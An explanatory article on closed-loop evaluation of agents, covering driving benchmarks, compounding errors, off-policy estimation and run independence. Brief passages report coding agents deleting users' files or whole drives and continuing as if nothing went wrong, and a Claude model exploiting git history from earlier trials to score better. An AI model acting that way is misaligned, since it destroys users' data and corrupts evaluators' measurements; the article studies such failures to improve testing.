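# How to evaluate agents whose actions change what they observe next

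## What is closed-loop evaluation?

Closed-loop evaluation means scoring an agent while its actions take effect and determine what it observes next. An agent here is any system that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result, such as a program that steers a car or plays a video game, or a language model that types commands into a computer. In open-loop evaluation, the evaluator shows the agent recorded situations, asks what it would do in each, and scores the answers. The next situation is the same whatever the agent answers. A written driving theory test is open-loop, while the practical test on the road is closed-loop.

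Some authors, including Ren and Ahn (2026) in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, use the phrase differently, to mean feeding evaluation results back into the agent's development and into the evaluators themselves.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a laptop's disk is almost full, and its owner asks a language-model agent to free 20 GB without losing any personal files. The task consists of this request, the laptop's starting state, and a criterion for success. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the harness, runs the model's commands and returns their output. The model then issues its next command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The agent is the model and the harness together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise defines an evaluation as scoring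 the two together. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives information from (the files, the operating system, the network).

The agent first lists the largest folders. The listing is an observation, and it includes a 25 GB cache, which programs can rebuild, and a 22 GB folder named "export_old", which holds the only copies of the owner's photos. The agent then deletes "export_old", which is an action. An action and the observation that follows it make up one step.

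What the agent sees on the laptop changes after this action. The disk shows 22 GB more free space, so the task looks finished. But a search for image files returns almost nothing, and the photo program reports a missing library. An agent that had cleared the cache would not have seen these messages or had to decide how to respond to them.

A run is one attempt at the task, from start to stop. Reinforcement-learning papers call it an episode, and Anthropic calls it a trial. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's observations and actions during a run. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. Policies are usually probabilistic because a language model samples its words, so the same agent looking at the same listing may clear the cache in one run and delete the photos in another. To run the agent again, the evaluator needs a second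 laptop in the original condition, or more likely a fresh virtual copy. Each such copy is an environment instance.

A developer asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, attributes 36% of its cases to wording that favours a tidy end state, such as "clean up" or "optimize storage", which led agents to delete or overwrite the originals. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports with real or demonstrated harm, 39% involved deletions. Where recoverability was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, and where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on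 as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. These figures show that an agent may work for some time in an environment it has damaged without noticing, but they can't show how often such accidents occur, because people don't report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

### From trajectories to a score

The same loop can be written as a probability. Let $o_1$ be the first observation, including the request, $a_1$ the first action, and so on. The history before the agent's choice at step $t$ is everything so far, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The policy $\pi$ assigns each possible action a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. The environment has response probabilities of its own, $E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. A folder listing has one definite answer, so its probability is 1, but a website may or may not load, and the car ahead may or may not brake. A trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps then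 has the probability

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) uses this form for language-model agents, with an extra factor for the choice of task. Each factor in the product depends on the whole history before it, so the steps are not treated as independent. The environment terms $p$ and $E$ are the same for every agent, so they cancel when we divide the probability of a trajectory under one agent by its probability under another, leaving only the two agents' action probabilities. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) relies on the same cancellation to measure how human-like an agent's choices are. Two agents therefore differ only in $\pi$, but $\pi$ also determines which histories come up, which makes agents awkward to test.

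To get from trajectories to performance, the evaluator attaches a reward $r_t$ to each step and adds them up into the return, $R(\tau) = r_1 + \dots + r_T$. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor; the plain sum is the case without one.) The performance of a policy is its expected return, the average over all trajectories weighted by how likely the agent is to produce them:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} P_\pi(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

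*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2026) illustrates the notation with WebShop, a simulated online shop. The observation is the current web page with the shopping instruction, and the action is a search or a click written as text. The shop then returns the next page and a reward.

Often the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. In that case, $J(\pi)$ is the probability of success. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. On the laptop, we would check how much disk space is free and whether the photos are present.

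Nobody computes the sum for $J(\pi)$ directly. With 100 possible commands at each of ten steps there are already $10^{20}$ sequences of actions, and for most environments no one can write $E$ down. Running the agent gets round both problems, because a run is a random draw from $P_\pi$: the agent supplies its actions and the environment its responses, with the right probabilities and without anyone knowing them. The evaluator carries out $n$ runs and takes the mean,

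$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i),$$

which is correct on average for any $n$ and settles towards $J(\pi)$ as $n$ grows, provided the runs are independent.

One run is a poor substitute for several, even for an agent that looks deterministic. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes repeated runs of the language model Qwen3-32B on a task from Django, a widely used web framework. The sampling temperature was 0, at which a model should always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and the second a whole directory, so they got different output. The first then inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and passed. The initial difference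 probably came from rounding and scheduling in the software that serves the model, and it grew because each run's actions changed what the agent observed next.

An evaluator who uses the formula for $\hat{J}$ still has to choose how to repeat the runs, when to stop each one, and how to summarise the resulting reward and harm.

### Why no fixed test set covers two agents

Open-loop evaluation examines the agent's choices on histories from someone else's runs, usually a human expert's. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving systems, distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests by the distribution of states on which a policy is scored. An open-loop test uses the states the expert reaches, while a closed-loop test uses the states the policy itself reaches.

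Language-model agents face both kinds of test. Mind2Web shows an agent stored snapshots of websites and compares its next action with a human's, whereas Terminal-Bench lets the agent run commands in a working terminal. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls these offline and online environments. It uses "open-loop" for an agent that decides its entire plan after the first observation, so readers need to check what each paper means by the term.

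Suppose the laptop from the earlier example moves deleted folders to the trash and frees the space only when someone empties it. The recorded runs come from careful humans, who always move the cache to the trash and then empty the trash. The record therefore contains two situations, the untouched laptop and the laptop with the cache in the trash. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time in each has an open-loop score of 90%.

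When the agent runs on its own, it moves the cache to the trash in 90% of runs and then empties the trash in 90% of those, so it succeeds this way in 81% of all runs. In the remaining 10% of runs, its first command moves the photos to the trash instead. The record doesn't include this situation, and emptying the trash, which was correct in the record, would now permanently delete the photos. The correct command would restore the photos and delete the cache. If the agent does that one time in ten, its chance of success after a first error is 10%, where the open-loop score would suggest 90%. Its overall success rate is then 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, and its failure rate is 18%, nearly double the 10% expected from the open-loop score.

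Half of the failures (9% of runs) leave the disk full but the photos intact, and the other half destroy the photos. The second step of the open-loop test could not have revealed the destroyed photos, because the trash holds nothing of value in any recorded situation.

An agent can also depart from the record without making a mistake. For example, another agent might begin 60% of its runs by uninstalling a large unused game. This is a sensible step that a fair scorer would accept, but it leaves behind some files that need clearing by hand, which the agent does correctly only 40% of the time.

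| Situation after the first command | In the record? | First agent | Second agent | Chance that the next command is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache in the trash | Yes | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Game uninstalled, leftovers remain | No | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Photos in the trash | No | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Overall success** | | **82%** | **52%** | |

Both agents score 90% on the recorded situations, but in use one succeeds 82% of the time and the other 52%. A stricter scorer that accepted only the humans' own first command would underrate the second agent, marking it right in just 30% of cases on the untouched laptop. According to the driving survey, open-loop and closed-loop results also disagree partly because open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives.

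Adding the missing situations to the test set helps only until the next agent reaches different ones. The leftovers from the game are central to judging the second agent but irrelevant to the first, which never sees them, and a third agent might start by compressing the owner's videos. Fujikawa and colleagues make the general point that the histories in a shared set of trajectories need not be the ones an agent reaches through its own actions. An evaluator also can't use another agent's finished runs instead. Averaging more of the second agent's runs only brings the mean return closer to 52%, which is the wrong estimate for the first agent. Liu and colleagues call this sort of direct averaging severely biased.

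The gap in these invented numbers is much smaller than one that Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured for real driving models making ordinary turns at junctions. NAVSIM, the benchmark developers mainly use to compare such models, scores a four-second plan made from one logged camera frame, which is why another survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), classes NAVSIM's first version as open-loop. The second version adds a later set of views, but the benchmark renders them in advance near the human driver's path, so a model still never sees a view that its own plan produced. Four leading models made successful plans for 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule. Gao and colleagues then had the same four models drive in three photorealistic simulators built from recorded drives. Under a more lenient rule, they passed between 9% and 68% of the turns,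 depending on the model and the simulator. The replayed human drives passed 88–100%.

Feedback from the models' own actions may not explain all of that. Models did much better in a simulator their developers had already worked with (64% of turns, against 36% in the other two), so familiarity also matters. Comparing results within one model and one simulator holds familiarity constant. When Gao and colleagues placed a model, garage, at positions the human driver had passed through, its plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of the frames inside a junction. This rose to 12% when garage drove on from positions it had reached by itself. Small errors also caused failures. Turning the car by 4° towards the outside of the bend as it entered the junction made another model, WA-JEPA, fail 14 of 44 turns that it had otherwise passed from every starting position.

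## Can recorded data replace running the agent?

Developers have good reasons to hope so, because tests on recorded data are faster, more repeatable and can't injure anyone. Each recorded frame needs only one plan, and a computer can score thousands of frames at once, whereas a simulator has to finish each moment before it can compute the next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that closed-loop testing in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, takes hours per model, and that one model's score can shift by about 5 points out of 100 between random seeds. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the recorded-data benchmark of the same name, reports that a deterministic planner gets an identical score each time it repeats the test.

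Recorded data also contains real images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) sharply criticize how researchers use recorded data, but they acknowledge that it captures complex, varied traffic that simulators often fail to reproduce. How much accuracy an evaluation loses by relying on recorded data depends largely on what happens after an agent's first mistake.

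### How errors compound

An imitator is an agent that has learned to copy an expert. An open-loop test measures the probability $\varepsilon$, at each step, that the imitator picks a different action from the expert's in the situations the expert visits. Suppose each step of a run receives a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the agent is off the road. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the imitator's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps $T$.

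The argument is short. Until the imitator makes an error, it is in a situation the expert could also have reached, so the open-loop error rate applies. The chance that its first error comes at any particular step is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and the chance that it has made one by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. After the first error $\varepsilon$ tells us nothing, because the recording doesn't cover the place where the imitator now finds itself. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is then at most $t\varepsilon$, and summing over the run gives

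$$C(\text{imitator}) - C(\text{expert}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2,$$

where $C$ is the expected total cost. The looser ceiling $\varepsilon T^2$ also covers an imitator whose errors bunch near the start, as long as they average $\varepsilon$ per step.

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If the agent can't recover from any error, a 100-step run loses 37 steps on average, while an open-loop test of 100 steps would show one error on average. Doubling the length of a run from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the average loss, from about 0.5 steps to about 2.

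The ceiling is a worst case, although *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some tasks reach quadratic growth. The paper also gives a milder bound for tasks in which the expert could repair the damage. If taking over after any single error would cost the expert at most $u$ extra, the imitator's total extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon T$. With $u = 3$ and an error rate of 1%, that is 3 steps in 100 rather than 37. On the laptop from the earlier example, the expert could repair the error of moving a file to the trash, but not that of emptying the trash.

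In the milder bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, so measuring it requires running the imitator, not just using recordings. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, deliberately lets the imitator act, has the expert supply the correct action for each situation the imitator reached, and trains the imitator again on the enlarged collection. Ross and colleagues tried it on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

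In later theory, how badly errors compound depends on the kind of action. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding looks fairly benign when the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, and a 2024 result removes the penalty for longer tasks just by changing the training loss. That doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose $\varepsilon$ counts mismatched actions. Continuous actions are harder to analyze this way because a steering angle, for example, practically never equals the expert's exactly, so $\varepsilon$ would be near 1 and the bound would be useless. A useful analysis has to track how a small deviation grows, and the same paper cites a proof that in some continuous tasks it grows exponentially whatever the learning procedure.

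So theory allows anything from a small discrepancy between open-loop and closed-loop results to a ruinous one. Driving researchers have measured it.

### Distance from the human's path

For years the usual open-loop measure was displacement error, the average distance in metres between the path a model planned and the path the human drove. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. One reason is that such measures penalize valid alternatives to what the human did, such as merging a little earlier or later, an example from *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021).

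The nuPlan benchmark was useful because it offers both kinds of test on the same recorded scenes. In its closed-loop tests, the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran a range of planners through all of these and found that open-loop and closed-loop scores were negatively correlated. Their clearest cases, scored from 0 to 100, were these:

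| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network that sees the route's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Rule for following the car ahead at a safe distance | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 candidate plans built from such rules and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
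| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with learned changes to the plan beyond two seconds | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open ignores other traffic, yet it had the best open-loop score of all the planners tested. In one scene, it correctly predicted the human's choice of lane, but once it was driving, it extrapolated its own small errors until it left the road. IDM received a low open-loop score in the same scene because it chose a different lane from the human, although it stayed safely in that lane.

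The PDM-Hybrid row is the most informative. The controller that steers nuPlan's simulated car uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so in PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues let a network adjust the later part to make it more like a human's. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but did not change the closed-loop scores.

Some of the rule-based planners' lead may come from the test itself. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which reports nuPlan's results, warns that the reacting vehicles follow a rule much like IDM's, which could favour IDM. But IDM scores just as well with replayed traffic, so this similarity can't be the main reason for its lead. PDM-Closed has a different advantage, since it picks plans with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's. IDM lacks this advantage and still beats PDM-Open by more than 20 points.

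Li, Yu and colleagues found that a still simpler planner, Ego-MLP, did well on recordings. It uses no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, then the standard dataset for this purpose, its average displacement error over three seconds was 0.35 metres. Two leading camera-based models, UniAD and VAD, had errors of 0.46 and 0.37 metres when they also received the car's motion. Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones barely changed its plans, although it could no longer detect anything around it.

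This is largely because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. The choice of measure matters too. Li, Yu and colleagues counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road, and found that Ego-MLP's did in 2.9% of cases and UniAD's in 1.6%. This was still an open-loop test on the same recordings, but it penalised dangerous plans that displacement error had missed.

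Displacement error is still a poor predictor of driving performance with newer models. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared offline error with driving in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km and found an even weaker relationship than earlier work on simpler towns had. Forecasts of other road users' behavior raise the same problem. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, found that a more accurate forecasting model doesn't always lead to better driving, and that in some cases the planner performed as well or better with a version that had up to 86% fewer parameters.

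Aich and colleagues also tried to improve the measure. Recordings consist mostly of uneventful driving, so an average over all frames can hide errors in the few that matter. To find those frames, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off, and gave errors more weight where its outputs varied more. This raised the correlation with closed-loop results by over 13% in CARLA, and by more on a small remote-controlled car that they drove on real paths. The method assumes that outputs vary more where the network is likely to fail, so an error where they vary little would still receive little weight.

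### Scoring what a plan would do

NAVSIM scores each four-second plan by its consequences. It moves a simulated car along the planned path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Hitting a road user or leaving the road normally brings the score for that scene to zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress along the route, safety margin and comfort.

The benchmark also excludes scenes that a car could handle by simply keeping its speed and direction, and scenes where the labels seemed wrong. This filtering cut such a car's score from 79% to 22%, while the human drivers' score rose from 91% to 95%. On the filtered test, a network given only the car's own state reaches 66% and the four models with cameras reach 83% or 84%, so a planner can no longer match the leading models without observing the road.

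To check the score against closed-loop driving, *NAVSIM* also ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in nuPlan's simulator. For each of the five types of planner, the new score tracked the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's displacement-based score did. *NAVSIM* still warns that a high score doesn't always mean good closed-loop driving, and strongly encourages developers to use a simulator such as CARLA as well.

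The pre-rendered views in NAVSIM's second version are there to test what happens after a small error. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, place them around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road. The planner first makes a plan from the real frame, which ends at some point $\hat{x}$. It then makes a new plan from each rendered view, and the view at position $x_i$ counts with weight

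$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Views close to where the planner's own plan would have taken the car thus dominate, and the final score is this weighted average multiplied by the score for the first plan.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for one-stage versions and almost zero for displacement error. It also needed a sixth as many interactions with the environment. This is the strongest case so far for prepared data, but the conditions were favourable. The planners ranged from ones that hold a constant speed to capable rule-based systems, and a spread that wide makes a high correlation easier to get. They were given the true positions of everything around them and did not have to interpret camera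 images. The closed-loop runs lasted eight seconds, so errors had little time to build up. Cao and colleagues also chose the weighting after comparing how well different versions correlated with the closed-loop scores, so part of the gain over one stage may not carry over to new planners.

### The NAVSIM and Bench2Drive comparison

Wang and colleagues studied the harder question of whether NAVSIM's score predicts how well camera-based models drive whole routes. Their closed-loop measure comes from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA that cover 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. They gathered published results for 15 methods rather than running any models themselves. Eight of those methods had scores on both benchmarks.

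They report rank correlations ($\rho$), which range from 1 when two orderings are the same to −1 when one is the reverse of the other, with 0 meaning no relationship. Across seven methods, they give $\rho = -0.36$ between displacement error and driving score. Lower error is better, so a perfect measure would have $\rho = -1$. The reported value probably overstates the relationship, as recalculating it from the seven pairs of values they list gives about −0.14. With so few methods, neither value is distinguishable from no relationship.

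For NAVSIM's score and driving score, on eight methods, $\rho$ is 0.90:

| Method | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress component | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50% |
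| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |

The two correlations come from different sets of methods and different scoring rules, so setting −0.36 beside 0.90 makes the study's comparison look cleaner than it is. Three methods do appear in both sets. UniAD has the best displacement error of the three, followed by Hydra-MDP and then Hydra-NeXt, but their driving performance is in the reverse order. NAVSIM's score ranks all three correctly.

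Among the components of NAVSIM's score, progress along the route is the best single predictor of driving score ($\rho = 0.83$), followed by staying on the road (0.71), the safety margin (0.59) and avoiding collisions (0.45). Wang and colleagues attribute the low correlation for collisions to how little the methods differ, since all eight avoid them in 97.8–99.5% of cases. They also found that multiplying only the collision, staying-on-the-road and progress components gives the same $\rho$ of 0.90 as the full score. This match is less informative than it seems, because the product ranks the eight methods in exactly the same order as the full score.

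SafeDrive is the main exception. It has the best results of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and safety margin, yet it falls from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution. A car that keeps well clear of everything scores well over NAVSIM's four seconds, but over a whole route it misses gaps and green lights, falls behind and collects penalties for driving too slowly.

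This is plausible, but their own data count against it. Bench2Drive results can follow either of two protocols. The CARLA v2 protocol multiplies the driving score by 0.70 for every infraction for driving too slowly, while the Bench2Drive protocol reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. Wang and colleagues state that the scores for all eight methods follow the Bench2Drive protocol. If so, penalties for slowness can't have lowered SafeDrive's score. If its score did include them, it would not be comparable with the other seven. SafeDrive also wasn't especially slow on NAVSIM, where it made more progress than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two methods that overtook it on Bench2Drive. Caution may have hurt it in some other way, for instance by leaving it stuck in traffic, but the published totals are not detailed enough to tell.

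The choice of protocol alone has a large effect on scores. Four methods have published scores under both protocols, and these are 3 to 8 points higher under the Bench2Drive protocol. Hydra-NeXt, for example, scores 73.9 under the Bench2Drive protocol and 65.9 under the other. SafeDrive trails Hydra-NeXt by 7 points, so mixing the two protocols could reverse a ranking like this.

Eight methods is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around the 0.90 correlation is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The interval around progress's 0.83 is about 0.3 to 0.97, which includes the values for all the other components, so progress may not be the component with the highest correlation. Most of the driving scores come from single runs. The methods differ in cameras, network and training data as well as in how they plan, and published tables may not always describe the same version of a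 model on both benchmarks. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which by itself would produce a high correlation between almost any two sensible driving tests.

### Within one family of models

Comparing models that differ only in scale avoids many of those complications. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), the driverless taxi company Waymo trained a series of models with the same architecture and training objective, increasing parameters and data together. The open-loop loss, which measures how badly a model predicts recorded movements, fell smoothly as training compute grew.

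They then let the models drive in 30-second simulated scenes, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. The number of failed scenes $\eta$ fell in a similar way,

$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K,$$

where $C$ is training compute, $b$ is negative, and $K$ is the number of failures that more compute would not remove. Within the series, then, a model with lower open-loop loss also failed less often when it drove. The Waymo researchers suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in architecture, size and objective all at once.

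Two details of the set-up make the agreement less surprising. First, a scene counted as failed if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The two progress criteria measure resemblance to the human, as does the open-loop loss. Second, before the comparison, the researchers used closed-loop runs to make all the models about equally assertive. They could not have made that adjustment from recorded data alone. The result is still encouraging for a developer who wants to know whether a larger version of the same model is worth training.

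### Reweighting old runs

Sometimes the recordings contain another agent's complete runs, including the rewards. Off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid the bias of simply averaging the returns from these runs. It weights each run according to how likely the new agent would have been to produce it.

Let $\beta$ be the policy of the agent that produced the logs and $\pi$ the policy of the agent we want to evaluate. The environment's probabilities cancel, as before, so the correction for run $i$ needs only the action probabilities:

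$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid h_t)}, \qquad \hat{J}_{\text{off}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,R(\tau_i).$$

The ratio $w_i$ is called an importance weight. Suppose the old agent cleared the laptop's cache, which counts as success, in half of its runs and deleted the photos in the other half. The new agent clears the cache 90% of the time. Each successful log gets the weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each failed one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimated success rate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.9, which matches the new agent's actual rate and didn't require running it.

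Reweighting recorded runs works only if the old agent sometimes did whatever the new one might do. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) states this condition as an upper limit on the ratio $\pi/\beta$. If the agent never uninstalled the game in any recorded run, reweighting can't show what happens after it does. Recordings of careful experts are particularly poor material because such experts rarely do anything unusual. Recordings of human experts also lack the probability of each action, so the evaluator has to estimate $\beta$ as well.

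The method is unreliable for long runs even when the condition holds. Suppose that the new agent always takes one particular action at each step and that the old agent took it half the time. After 20 steps, the chance that an old run matches is $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million. A matching run gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero. With a thousand logs, the estimated success rate will almost certainly be 0, however good the new agent is. In the rare case that one log matches and was successful, the estimate will be about 1,049, or 104,900%. The estimates would average out to the correct value over many such sets of logs, but an evaluator has only one set.

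The evaluator would need about 105 million logs to get a standard error of 0.1 for an agent that always succeeds. Running the new agent 25 times would give a standard error of 0.1 or less, whatever its success rate.

Similar agents are much easier to compare. If the old agent took the new one's action 95% of the time instead of half the time, 36% of its 20-step runs would match, and a few hundred logs could give a useful answer. Off-policy evaluation therefore suits a small change to an agent already in use, provided the developers saved the old agent's action probabilities. Aich and colleagues note that the method has high variance in complex settings and that researchers have yet to adapt it to environments like CARLA.

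One way to reduce the variance is to weight each reward only by the actions that came before it, so that later choices don't add noise to earlier rewards. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as in many tasks for language-model agents. Doubly robust estimators start from a learned model that predicts the return the new agent would get, and use the weighted logs to correct the model's errors. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the action probabilities are right, and it varies less if the model is good. But the corrections still depend on matching logs. In the example above, only about one log in a thousand matches after ten steps, so beyond that point the estimate would depend almost entirely on the model's predictions.

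All of this assumes that every run begins in the same environment. Chandak and colleagues describe a toy robot that can do its daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the rewards for both walking and running on later days. If each day of running reduced all future rewards by 2%, a robot that always ran would earn less than 8 from the thirteenth day on, while one that always walked would still earn 8. If the logs come mostly from days of running, they will show the rewards for walking declining too, and an evaluator who attributes the decline to the passage of time will wrongly conclude that the rewards of a robot that always walked would also decline.

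Chandak and colleagues handle this by applying importance weights twice. They use the first set to estimate how the new policy would have performed on each past day, and the second to estimate how that performance would have changed by the next day if the new policy had been running. They must assume that the way actions change the environment stays the same over time. The second set of weights also increases the variance.

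### What recordings can settle

Recorded data is good for exposing particular faults. Li, Yu and colleagues found without a simulator that VAD would plan almost the same path with its cameras blanked, so their finding doesn't depend on how realistic any simulator is. A plan that runs over a pedestrian in a recorded scene is also bad whatever the agent might have done next. Waymo's results suggest that evaluators can also use recordings to pick the more promising versions of a model, so that fewer need a slow closed-loop test.

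Defenders of recorded data can fairly add that nearly all the studies above treat simulator results as the truth. If a planner does well on real images and badly in CARLA, part of the cause may be CARLA's artificial images or unrealistic reactions from simulated traffic. The one exception here is the test by Aich and colleagues, but they drove a small remote-controlled car, which is very different from a taxi in city traffic.

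A score computed from recorded data can rank agents well and still be a poor guide to how often they succeed. UniAD scores 83 out of 100 on NAVSIM, which uses recorded data, but completes 16% of routes without an infraction on Bench2Drive, which runs the agent in simulation. SafeDrive scores 92 and completes 42%. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing which of two models to improve. But deciding whether to let either one drive requires running it to measure how often it fails and whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

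## When do repeated runs count as independent?

Averaging the returns of many runs works only if the runs are independent. Every run has to begin in the state the task intends, and nothing that happens in one run may alter another. In the earlier notation, the probability of the whole set of trajectories must be the product of their separate probabilities,

$$P(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\pi(\tau_i).$$

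The product no longer holds if the environment's responses in one run depend on what happened in another.

Suppose a coding agent solves a task half the time when it starts from scratch, and the evaluator runs it ten times on one machine without cleaning up in between. Once a run succeeds, its solution stays on the disk, and every later run finds and copies it. Run $i$ then fails only if none of the first $i$ runs solves the task from scratch, so its chance of success is $1 - 0.5^i$. The average over the ten runs is 90%, although the agent's success rate from a clean start is 50%. With a hundred runs the average would be 99%, so adding runs makes the estimate worse.

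In Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) from previous trials. What an early run leaves behind can also lower later scores, for example if it fills the disk or locks an account that later runs need.

### What runs can safely share

Two runs are independent if nothing that happens in one can affect the other's result. Independent runs usually still share a model, harness and task, and they may all fail for the same reason. Sharing a model doesn't make runs dependent, because nothing the agent does in one run changes the model that the next run uses.

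Runs that don't influence one another can still be biased by a condition they share. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the request doesn't name a provider. The test ran under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in the file paths the agent saw. The agent picked Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether it would have done so without this unintended hint. Repeating the test under the same user name would only have given a more precise estimate of how often the agent picks Azure when the hint is present.

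Computing resources can be a shared condition or a link between runs, depending on how the evaluator allocates them. A fixed cap for each run is a shared condition, and it becomes part of what the benchmark measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no cap on memory and processors than with the strictest cap. If the runs compete for one machine's memory instead, they are linked, because a heavy computation in one run can crash another.

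Anthropic noticed informally that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers answer more slowly. Runs in the same slow hour don't affect each other, but the same slowdown can lower all their scores. An evaluator who wants to know how the agent does on a typical day should spread the runs over several days, as Anthropic recommends.

### How one run reaches another

Most evaluators run each task in a container, a sealed-off software environment that a computer can create and delete quickly. This removes some links between runs but not others:

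| Route | What can carry over | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Files and caches on the machine | A finished solution, a full disk | A fresh container or virtual machine for each run |
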